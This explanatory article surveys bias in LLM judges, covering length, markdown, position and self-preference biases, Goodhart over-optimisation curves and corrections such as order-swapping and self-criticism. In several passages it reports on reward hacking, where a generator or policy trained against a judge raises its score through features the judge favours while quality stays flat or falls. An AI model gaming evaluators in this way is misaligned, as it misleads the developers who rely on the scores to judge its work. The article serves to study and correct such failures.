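# Evaluator bias and convergence in LLM-as-judge pipelines: when judge preferences shape outputs

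## How a judge's preferences can reach the output

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, rank or criticise output, usually text or code from another language model. Developers turned to such judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, while a judge can mark thousands of answers overnight at a small fraction of the price. Judges now rank chatbots, grade medical advice and choose which of several drafts a user sees. Many also supply the training signal for new models.

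LLM judges are well known to respond to features that have no bearing on the quality they should measure, such as the length of an answer, its formatting or its place in a list. A systematic effect of this kind on the verdict is a *judge bias*. If the verdict only fills a leaderboard, the only harm is a wrong ranking. The harm goes further in a *loop*, which is any arrangement where the verdict changes later outputs. The model or agent whose outputs the judge marks is the *generator*. In a loop, a judge's preference for long answers can make the generator's answers longer. Finding out whether they are also better requires a *reference measure*, a check of quality that stays outside the loop, such as hidden software tests or blind human ratings.

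### Three formats

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares the three main formats in which judges give verdicts. In direct scoring, the judge sees one output and gives it a number. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must write out its reasoning before giving a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

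In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. The guide's sample prompt for this format replaces clarity with "depth of explanation". A long answer can meet that criterion more easily than a short one, so the prompt's wording may introduce a preference for longer answers before the judge's own habits have any effect.

In rubric-based judging, the judge checks the output against each criterion in a written list, often weighted. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 test cases. Some are negative, so meeting them lowers the generator's score. In a variant, the judge picks one score level from a list of descriptions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this amounts to a multiple-choice question, and found that models tend to pick options at particular positions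 in the list. Shuffling the options a few times reduced the resulting error for most models.

### From verdict to output

The simplest way for a judge's preferences to reach the output is through selection, as in best-of-n sampling. The generator writes n candidates for the same request, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the top one. The generator doesn't change, so the judge's preferences affect only which candidate is kept.

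To select among outputs, a judge must tell apart candidate answers to the same request, which is harder than its overall agreement with people suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept, but choosing by them captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have made over random choice. The judge and the reference labels agreed mostly about which prompts drew weak answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured share from 21%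 to 61%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both shares.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on the work of research agents, found that they were worse at picking out a verified piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at telling it from one. Some of that drop is expected, because each extra alternative is another chance to err, but a judge in a best-of-n loop faces the same harder task. When it cannot separate the candidates by quality, whatever else affects its scores determines which one it picks.

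A judge's preferences can shape the output more when the generator revises its drafts using the judge's comments. A judge that writes comments as well as scores is called a *reviewer agent*. The generator reads the comments and writes a new draft, sometimes several times. A score is only one number per draft, but a comment can name the feature the judge prefers, so the generator doesn't have to find it by trial and error. For example, a reviewer agent that prefers hedged conclusions can request more hedging.

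Some systems rewrite the generator's instructions instead of its drafts. The prompt optimiser GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects a score for each, along with written feedback such as compiler errors or failed rubric items. A language model reads the results and proposes new instructions. If these score better than the current prompt on the same batch, GEPA adds them to a pool of candidates and tests them on a larger set.

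*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls the step that these loops share "keep-if-better". When an LLM judge supplies both the score and the feedback, its preference can be written explicitly into the prompt, where it then shapes every output the prompt produces.

Training carries a judge's preference into the model's weights, where it remains after the judge is removed. In reinforcement learning, the generator, or *policy*, answers a prompt, receives a reward and shifts towards answers with higher rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the reward is a judge's rubric score, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), one model writes answers, judges them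 without seeing the solutions, and trains on pairs that rank an accepted answer above a rejected one. Pombal and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own judgments may learn to satisfy its own preferences without getting better at the task.

People also adapt to AI judges, even without receiving a verdict. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor described their approach to a task as more analytical than those who expected a human did (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale). A field test with 278 freelancers found a difference in the same direction, though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. The participants were responding to what they believed AI rewards. If that belief is wrong, a judge can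 shift human work towards qualities it does not prefer.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues, who also trained models against judges with a deliberately planted bias, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score can be treated as the sum of the output's quality, the judge's bias and random noise. Noise changes when the same judge scores the same output again, while bias persists because it depends on some feature of the output, such as its length. This is a simplification, since length can help a reader in one task and waste time in another, but it explains why averaging repeated scores from the same judge doesn't remove bias.

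If the noise in each of a judge's scores is independent, averaging 16 scores cuts the noise to a quarter of its typical size. Averaging doesn't reduce the judge's bias, which is the same in every score. Showing the judge two answers in both orders cancels a preference for whichever comes first, because each answer benefits once. It doesn't cancel a preference for the longer answer, because the same answer benefits both times.

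Adding different judges removes only the bias they don't share. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates that if the biases of k judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel removes bias about as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging their scores still reduces the noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel's verdict looks much more reliable but is almost as biased as one judge's. Language models trained on similar data could easily have biases this highly correlated.

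In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (July 2026), Xu, Zeng and colleagues found the same limit in pairwise judging. They built pools of 30 answers to a factual question, five of them wholly correct, and gave some answers wordy, authoritative-sounding padding regardless of their accuracy. Counting wins under Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recovered only half of the five correct answers, and further comparisons did not help. More verdicts estimate the sum of quality and judge preference more precisely, but they cannot separate the two, because either can produce the same record of wins. Separating them requires outside information, such as trusted labels or short and long versions of the same content. Across fifteen judges, the preference for padding was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones.

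### Picking the best of 16

A small calculation shows how selecting by a biased score affects the output. A generator writes 16 candidates for one request. Each has a quality Q and a style S, which covers whatever the judge likes that doesn't bear on quality. Q and S are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is Q + S, with no noise.

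The sum has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The largest of 16 independent standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Quality and style contribute equally to the variance of the score. On average, each therefore accounts for half of the winner's total, and the winner is 1.25 standard deviations above the average candidate in both.

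An unbiased judge would have delivered 1.77 in quality. The biased judge still improved the output considerably, which is one reason people keep using biased judges.

If all 16 candidates are equally good, their scores differ only because of style. The winner is then 1.77 standard deviations above the average in the style the judge prefers, but no better than the rest. A loop that runs for many rounds may approach this case by fixing the obvious faults early. Once the remaining candidates are about equally good, the judge selects mostly on taste.

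If the judge's score also includes a noise term as large as quality and style, each of the three gains 1.77/√3, or about 1.02, so noise accounts for a third of the gain in the winners' scores. Across a thousand winners, selection still shifts style in a common direction, but the noise adds no common shift to the outputs. Selection also makes the winners more alike. Without noise, the spread of their style falls from 1 to about 0.80, as does the spread of their quality. If the candidates are equally good, the spread of style falls to about 0.54.

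Hu and Tang measured how much luck inflates the reported score. They let small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions on tasks with known answers, so a judge's preferences could not affect the scoring. With 16 test items, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256 items, it did so by 1 to 5. A larger test set greatly reduces this kind of error but does not correct bias.

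### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation curves

Goodhart's law is the general warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart published the underlying idea in 1975, but the wording came later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern form to Hoskin in 1996, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites Strathern in 1997.

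Gao and colleagues measured the effect described by Goodhart's law in a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. The models they used, from the GPT-3 generation, are now dated, but later research still builds on the work. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model, a network that outputs a score, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised outputs against those smaller models and tracked the gold score as the reference measure. The score that a loop optimises, here the smaller model's, is called the *proxy score*.

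They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard distance between probability distributions, and set d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 16 gives a d of about 1.35. With the starting model's gold score at zero, the curves are:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

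R is the gold score. The constant α describes how well the proxy works at first, and β describes how quickly it goes wrong. Both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while a larger generator peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score.

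The best-of-16 example has no such peak. Increasing the number of candidates to 1,000 raises both quality and style to about 2.3, and quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues prove that whenever quality and error are independent and normally distributed, quality rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in score, equal to quality's share of the score's variance. Quality therefore stops rising once candidates no longer differ in quality, because that share is then zero.

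Selecting outputs by judge score can also stop improving quality because of how the judge's errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of quality and very large ones are rare enough (light-tailed), stronger selection raises quality without limit. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality (heavy-tailed), selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns expected quality to its starting level, because an extreme score is then almost always an extreme error. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, though they warn that independence probably fails in practice. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 cannot make an unbounded error, but a phrase that reliably earns bad work a 10 would do much the same damage.

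Quality falls only if the feature that the judge rewards trades off against it. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Longer answers may be better within the range that a reward model has seen, so it learns to reward length, and optimisation then pushes answers past the point where more length helps. They attribute the downward bend in their curves mainly to this kind of failure. A strong preference can lower quality from the start. If quality and style correlate at −0.5 and the judge gives style three times the weight of quality, picking the best of 16 lowers quality by a third of a standard deviation.

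The constants from 2022 do not carry over to a current model working from a written prompt. The advice to measure at several levels of *optimisation pressure* (how strongly the loop selects for higher scores) still applies, because a loop that helps with four candidates may do harm with four hundred.

### Convergence on the judge, and what resembles it

*Convergence on the judge* means that outputs become more alike in features the judge rewards, without a matching gain on the reference measure. Showing it requires evidence of both the increased similarity and the lack of a matching gain. Convergence overlaps with reward hacking, which Wang and colleagues define as a rise in the bias part of the score while true quality stays the same or falls. But reward hacking can occur without convergence if a generator exploits the judge in many different ways and its outputs remain as varied as before.

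Outputs also become more alike when they converge on a better answer. Correct solutions to a sum all give the same number, and good summaries of one article share its main facts. The reference measure rises in such cases, and a control run helps confirm that the outputs have improved. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics twice, changing only the reward. Rewarding the judge's approval inflated its verdicts by 0.14 and left accuracy flat, whereas rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 0.03 with no significant inflation.

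A shared house style is harder to distinguish from harmful convergence on the judge, because in both cases the outputs match and the reference measure does not move. For example, an organisation may want every report to open with a two-line summary. This is harmless as long as the style doesn't make the reports worse for readers and nobody counts the higher score as an improvement. It becomes harmful convergence when the loop discards better drafts because they lack the style, as the best-of-16 judge does, losing half a standard deviation of quality.

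In mode collapse, the generator repeats a few answers whatever the judge prefers, sometimes because earlier training had already narrowed its range. Running the loop again with a judge that has different preferences helps distinguish this from judge bias. If the outputs move towards the new judge's preferences, the original judge was influencing them. If the same few answers come back, the generator needs investigating, because a less biased judge will not restore the variety.

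## Testing judges for bias: five models and eight corrections

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of outputs before putting it into a loop. They compare its verdicts with human ones, or they change an irrelevant feature of the outputs and check whether the verdicts change. This is called *meta-evaluation*. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both kinds of test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. The study appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. Its runs date from April to June 2025, so it describes an older generation of judges.

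Its main test set, MT-Bench, is older still. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected human votes on pairs of chatbot answers to 80 questions and found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to popularise LLM judges. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. When they padded 23 answers by restating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, against 9% for GPT-4.

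Length bias also affected leaderboards. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model, so a model could rise in the ranking by writing longer answers. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of its terms, and reporting the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length.

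### Changing one feature at a time

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be right, because longer answers are often more complete. A tester can find out whether length itself affects the verdict by changing the length, holding the content fixed and counting how many verdicts change.

Soumik built 375 pairs of answers to test judges for bias. In 50 of them the two answers are identical, which tests for a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. Another 50 compare an answer in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) with the same content in plain prose, and 50 more repeat those pairs in the opposite order. To test for length bias, 50 pairs compare an answer with an expanded version that adds words but no new facts, and 25 compare a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. The remaining 150 compare answers from different models to test for self-preference.

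An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie, except for the 25 shortened answers, where the full version should win. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with the feature minus the share for the version without it. A judge that picks markdown in 88 of 100 pairs and prose in 12 scores 0.76. A score of zero means no overall preference, and a negative score means the judge prefers the version without the feature.

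Other researchers start with pairs in which one answer is better and try to mislead the judge. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (ICLR 2025), a catalogue of twelve biases, Ye, Wang and colleagues added features to the worse answer, such as an invented book reference, and counted how often six judges from 2024 kept their original choice. They also asked each judge the same question again, unchanged, because some verdicts reverse at random and would otherwise be counted as bias.

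*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which counts only the correct verdicts that become wrong when the answers are altered. To test most features of style, a language model adds the feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 10% of its correct verdicts across the twelve biases, and o4-mini changed 12%. Small models trained specifically as judges did much worse, changing up to 42%. Some judges that did well on the unaltered pairs were still easy to mislead.

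It is hard to test a judge for bias while holding the content of the answers fixed. One test in the ICLR catalogue adds faulty reasoning to an answer, but *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) points out that a judge is right to change its verdict in that case. JudgeBiasBench excludes such cases because it counts missing a fallacy as an error of ability, not a bias. Zhou and colleagues kept only those of its rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference, to make sure that the rewrites had not changed which answer was better. This left only 304 of 500 formatting pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown of Soumik's five judges, so the filter probably removed some pairs because the formatting had misled Gemini. If so, the benchmark understates any bias that other judges share with Gemini.

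Asking the judge for its reasons doesn't detect bias well, though it would be easier than building such pairs. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges rarely mention the cue that changed their verdict.

### Style, position and length

Style had by far the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown to the same content in prose, with scores from 0.40 for Llama to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored 0.10. The preference for markdown could reflect a real advantage in readability, so Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

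The sample of two human readers and 30 pairs is small, and the judges' preference for markdown varied with the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude picked markdown in every mathematics pair, but Claude had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and steps may well help a reader follow a calculation, so some of the judges' preference may be legitimate, though the human readers evidently did not prefer markdown as strongly.

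Soumik measured position bias on pairs of identical answers, which is an easy test, and calls it negligible, at no more than 0.04. The judges of 2023 also called identical answers a tie every time, yet they often changed their verdicts on similar answers when the order changed. Soumik's results on MT-Bench also suggest that order still mattered. One of the corrections asks for a verdict in both orders and records a tie if the two differ. It raised the number of ties from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o and from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of about 400 pairs. Some of those reversals may be random, and some judges may favour the first answer in one pair and the second in another, which would leave the average near zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models from April 2026, and still found position bias above 0.10 in two judges in active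 use.

The judges differed on length. Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the expanded answers, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude (−0.12) leaned slightly towards the short ones. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so GPT-4o and Claude may have no preference. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges recognised it at least 88% of the time. The three that preferred the expanded answers could evidently tell a complete answer from a truncated one, but they also rewarded length that added nothing.

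All these tests look for biases that researchers already suspected. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint of November 2026 from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead starts with cases where people and judges disagree and looks for features that could explain the difference. It then adds those features to answers on which people and judges had agreed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. Adding a focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%.

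GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrites, although markdown had seemed to have almost no effect on it in Soumik's test. The two results are compatible, because a comprehensive list may make an answer look more thorough as well as tidier, and a count of reversals includes random ones. Still, a developer who had run only the markdown test would have concluded that formatting did not affect GPT-4o's verdicts.

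### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of a judge's quality is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the human label. Soumik's best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a combined correction, matched 284 of 400 labels on MT-Bench, or 71.0%. Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for the number of matches expected if the judge gave out the same number of each verdict at random.

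| Verdict | Judge | Human labels | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 173 | 158 | 173 × 158 / 400 = 68.3 |
| Second answer better | 162 | 145 | 162 × 145 / 400 = 58.7 |
| Tie | 65 | 97 | 65 × 97 / 400 = 15.8 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 142.8 |

Chance alone would produce about 143 matches. The judge made 284, which is 141 more than chance, while perfect agreement would be 257 more than chance. Kappa is the ratio of these two differences, 141/257, or 0.549. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance.

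Kappa's adjustment for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is common. If 90 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything has a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found kappa values 33 to 41 points below raw agreement. However, kappa counts every mismatch of the same kind equally, so a judge that errs at random can have the same kappa as one that always errs towards markdown. In a best-of-n loop, only the second would push the outputs in a common direction.

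Both measures also depend on the human labels. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between human raters. But *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes it seem to match or surpass humans. A pooled label is steadier than any one rater's opinion, so a judge compared with it has an easier target than a person compared with another person. Soumik's 71% is also not directly comparable with the 80% from 2023, because Soumik counts a tie as a third possible verdict, which makes a match harder.

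### What the corrections achieved

Soumik's nine "strategies" are a plain baseline prompt and eight corrections. The main results cover four of the corrections. In the first three, the judge compares the answers in both orders, scores them on a five-part rubric, or reasons step by step before deciding. The fourth combines all three.

| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined correction | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined correction |
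|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | 0.28 |

The combined correction raised agreement substantially for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Flash's agreement was slightly higher than Claude's, though the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures. Flash also cost about a fifteenth as much per verdict. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

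Measured bias sometimes rose along with agreement. Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. The preference for longer answers increased in four of the five judges. The rubric may be partly responsible, since it includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which a long answer can more easily appear to have. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's length preference rose almost as much when it only reasoned step by step. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. But a developer who chose the combined correction for its agreement and then used the judge to select drafts could end up with longer drafts than with the plain prompt.

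Step-by-step reasoning was more effective against style bias, cutting it from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. No correction reduced length bias in all the judges.

Some of the improvement in agreement also had little to do with bias. The human labels on MT-Bench include 24% ties, while four of the judges declared a tie in only 3% to 4% of cases under the plain prompt. Swapping the order of the answers produces more ties, and some of them match the human ties. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, a tie is always wrong. The same correction lowered agreement there for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o.

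Simpler measures work on newer judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases in October 2026. They either warned the judge about a bias in advance or had it criticise its first verdict and decide again. Self-criticism helped in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, with gains of up to 15 points. An external detector trained on four of the biases was less dependable on the other three, where it made verdicts worse in five of nine cases.

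The judges' largest remaining weakness was invented authority. When a wrong answer cited fabricated studies and the right answer cited nothing, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 79% of the time and Gemma 4 only 51%, which is no better than guessing. A warning raised these figures to 91% and 75%. Self-criticism helped less because the judge often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still labelled its verdict unbiased.

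In the authority test, the citations always belong to the wrong answer, so a judge that ignores citations and a judge that has learned to penalise them would both score well. In a feedback loop, however, the judge that penalises citations would train the generator to leave out its sources. A test for overcorrection would need to include pairs in which the better answer has the citations.

Formatting looks much less dangerous in this study than in Soumik's. All three judges picked the correct plain answer over a wrong but well-formatted one more than 90% of the time. The two studies used different judges, but they also tested different things. Soumik's pairs have equal content, so only formatting can decide the verdict, while in Yin and colleagues' pairs a factual error outweighs the formatting. A preference that only decides close cases can do a lot of harm in a loop whose candidates are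 all roughly correct, even if it does little in a test with clear errors.

Two other kinds of correction act outside the prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 judge on examples in which the attractive answer was wrong, which reduced its share of reversed verdicts from 27% to 11%. Ordinary judge training without those examples reduced it only to 21%. *Auditing the Judge* keeps the model unchanged and subtracts the estimated effect of each feature from the verdict, much as AlpacaEval does for length. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 32% of the shifts caused by bias.

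Correcting a bias also requires knowing what it is. *BiasScope* (2026) searches automatically for biases missing from existing lists. On the harder benchmark that resulted, four of five strong judges did no better than guessing.

### Agreement before the loop has changed the outputs

Every agreement figure above comes from outputs that nobody had optimised against the judge. MT-Bench is an extreme case, since its answers come from 2023 chatbots, many of which made obvious mistakes. An optimisation loop changes the outputs, so the judge's agreement with people can change too.

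The best-of-16 judge from the previous section shows how. Its score is the sum of quality and style, which vary equally. It picks the better of two random answers with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between its score and true quality. At first ρ is 0.71 and the judge is right 75% of the time, which would look respectable in a validation study. Suppose that several rounds of revision remove the worst faults, halving the spread of quality while style varies as much as before. The same judge is then right 65% of the time, and 58% if the spread of quality falls to a quarter of its original value. Its preferences have not changed, but the answers differ less in quality.

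A judge's agreement with human readers can collapse when the generators improve, even without a loop. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) took a short-story judge that had originally agreed well with human readers and applied it to stories by newer models. Some of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Human readers preferred the reasoning models' stories 55% of the time, while the judge preferred them in 59 of 60 pairs. Anyone who trusted the judge because of its original validation would have greatly overstated readers' preference for these stories.

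Static tests are still useful for predicting the direction in which a judge may shift outputs. A judge with a markdown score of 0.76 is likely to select for markdown if the generator sometimes produces it. A fixed set of pairs can't be used to predict how far the outputs will move, because that depends on what the generator can vary and how strongly the loop selects. To learn whether the judge still agrees with people after optimisation, a developer has to collect new human labels on the loop's outputs.

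## News summaries and the question of self-preference

A summarising system can use one language model both to write summaries and to pick the best of them. This is risky if the judge has a *self-preference*, meaning it favours its own output over equally good output by another author. The summaries could then drift towards the model's own habits while their scores rise. Self-preference is hard to measure because it is difficult to establish that two summaries are equally good, and a judge that usually picks its own summary may have written the better one.

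### Recognising its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections: CNN/DailyMail, where summaries are three or four short highlights, and XSUM, where they are single sentences. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised every article, and both collections also included human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with another author's, with both unlabelled. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave to its own summary, so a judge with no preference would score 0.5.

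GPT-4 favoured its own summaries most, with self-preference scores of 0.91 on CNN and 0.71 on XSUM. GPT-3.5 scored 0.43 and 0.58, and Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both. GPT-4 was also the best at recognising its own summaries. It scored 0.75 on CNN and 0.67 on XSUM when the researchers asked which summary it had written, while the other two models were close to guessing.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 500 articles to recognize its own summaries. On XSUM, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Across the trained models, the two scores were almost linearly correlated.

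The straight-line relationship between recognition and preference is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer of two summaries, and the results fell on the same line. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer CNN summary, it scored 0.17 on recognition and 0.19 on preference. Training may have taught the model one way of choosing between two summaries, which it then used in both tests. In that case, the scores would move together even if recognition had no effect on preference.

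A test with labels gives more direct evidence. When each XSUM summary carried its author's name, GPT-4 gave its own summary a preference score of 0.73. When the researchers swapped the names, the score fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 now favoured the summary it had not written. On CNN, the swap made little difference (0.94 against 0.89). Author names can evidently affect the verdict, though developers can avoid this by leaving them out.

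Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. They note that any two models' self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so both must have favoured their own summaries on some articles. But a difference in judging skill could produce the same total. Suppose GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2 and judges quality accurately, giving its own summaries a score of 0.9, while Llama 2 guesses and gives its own 0.5. The total is 1.4, although neither model has any self-preference. In the experiment, Llama 2 was close to guessing, since it reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places.

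### Favouring familiar text

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggest a different cause. Judges may favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each word given the words before it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

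The researchers used chatbot answers on which people had already voted, rather than summaries. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The effect was about the same size whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, which supports the explanation that judges prefer familiar text. However, they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study.

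GPT-4's result has the same problem as the news summaries. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues treat the difference, 0.52, as its bias. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. In many of the other 278, the two answers may have been close in quality, and even a judge with no self-preference would agree with people less often on those.

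### A control for weak judging

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates self-preference from this kind of difficulty. The researchers have a judge compare its own output with a rival's, and use a reference measure, which they call an *oracle*, to decide which is better. For mathematics and code, the oracle is a known answer or a test. For news summaries, it is GPT-5, with a prompt the researchers tuned against a small set of human ratings.

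Self-preference is *legitimate* when the judge's own output really is better and *illegitimate* when it is worse. Let A be the share of cases in which the judge's output is better. Let L be the average probability that the judge gives its own output in those cases, and I the average probability that it gives its own output in the others. The judge's overall bias is the probability it gives itself minus the share of cases in which it deserves to win:

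bias = (1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L)

The first term is the average probability the judge gives its own summary when that summary is worse, and the second is the average probability it withholds when its summary is better, each weighted by how often that case occurs. Suppose a judge writes the better summary for 60 of 100 articles. It gives its own summary an average probability of 0.9 when that summary is better and 0.5 when it is worse. Its bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.14.

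In this example, all the unearned credit comes from cases where the judge may only be guessing, since a coin toss would also give 0.5. These cases are likely to be hard for the judge because its own attempt fell short, and a model that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. When the oracle rated the judge's output worse than a rival's, they replace the judge's output with one from another model that the oracle also rated worse than the rival's. The judge then compares this stand-in with the rival's output. If the judge is only uncertain which output is better, it should give the stand-in about the same probability as it gave its own output. Any extra probability for its own output counts as self-preference.

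They applied the control to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. Of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still showed statistically significant self-preference, and 21 showed none or the reverse. These rows show how much the results varied:

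| Judge and task | Probability given to its own worse output | Probability given to another model's worse output | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN summaries | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
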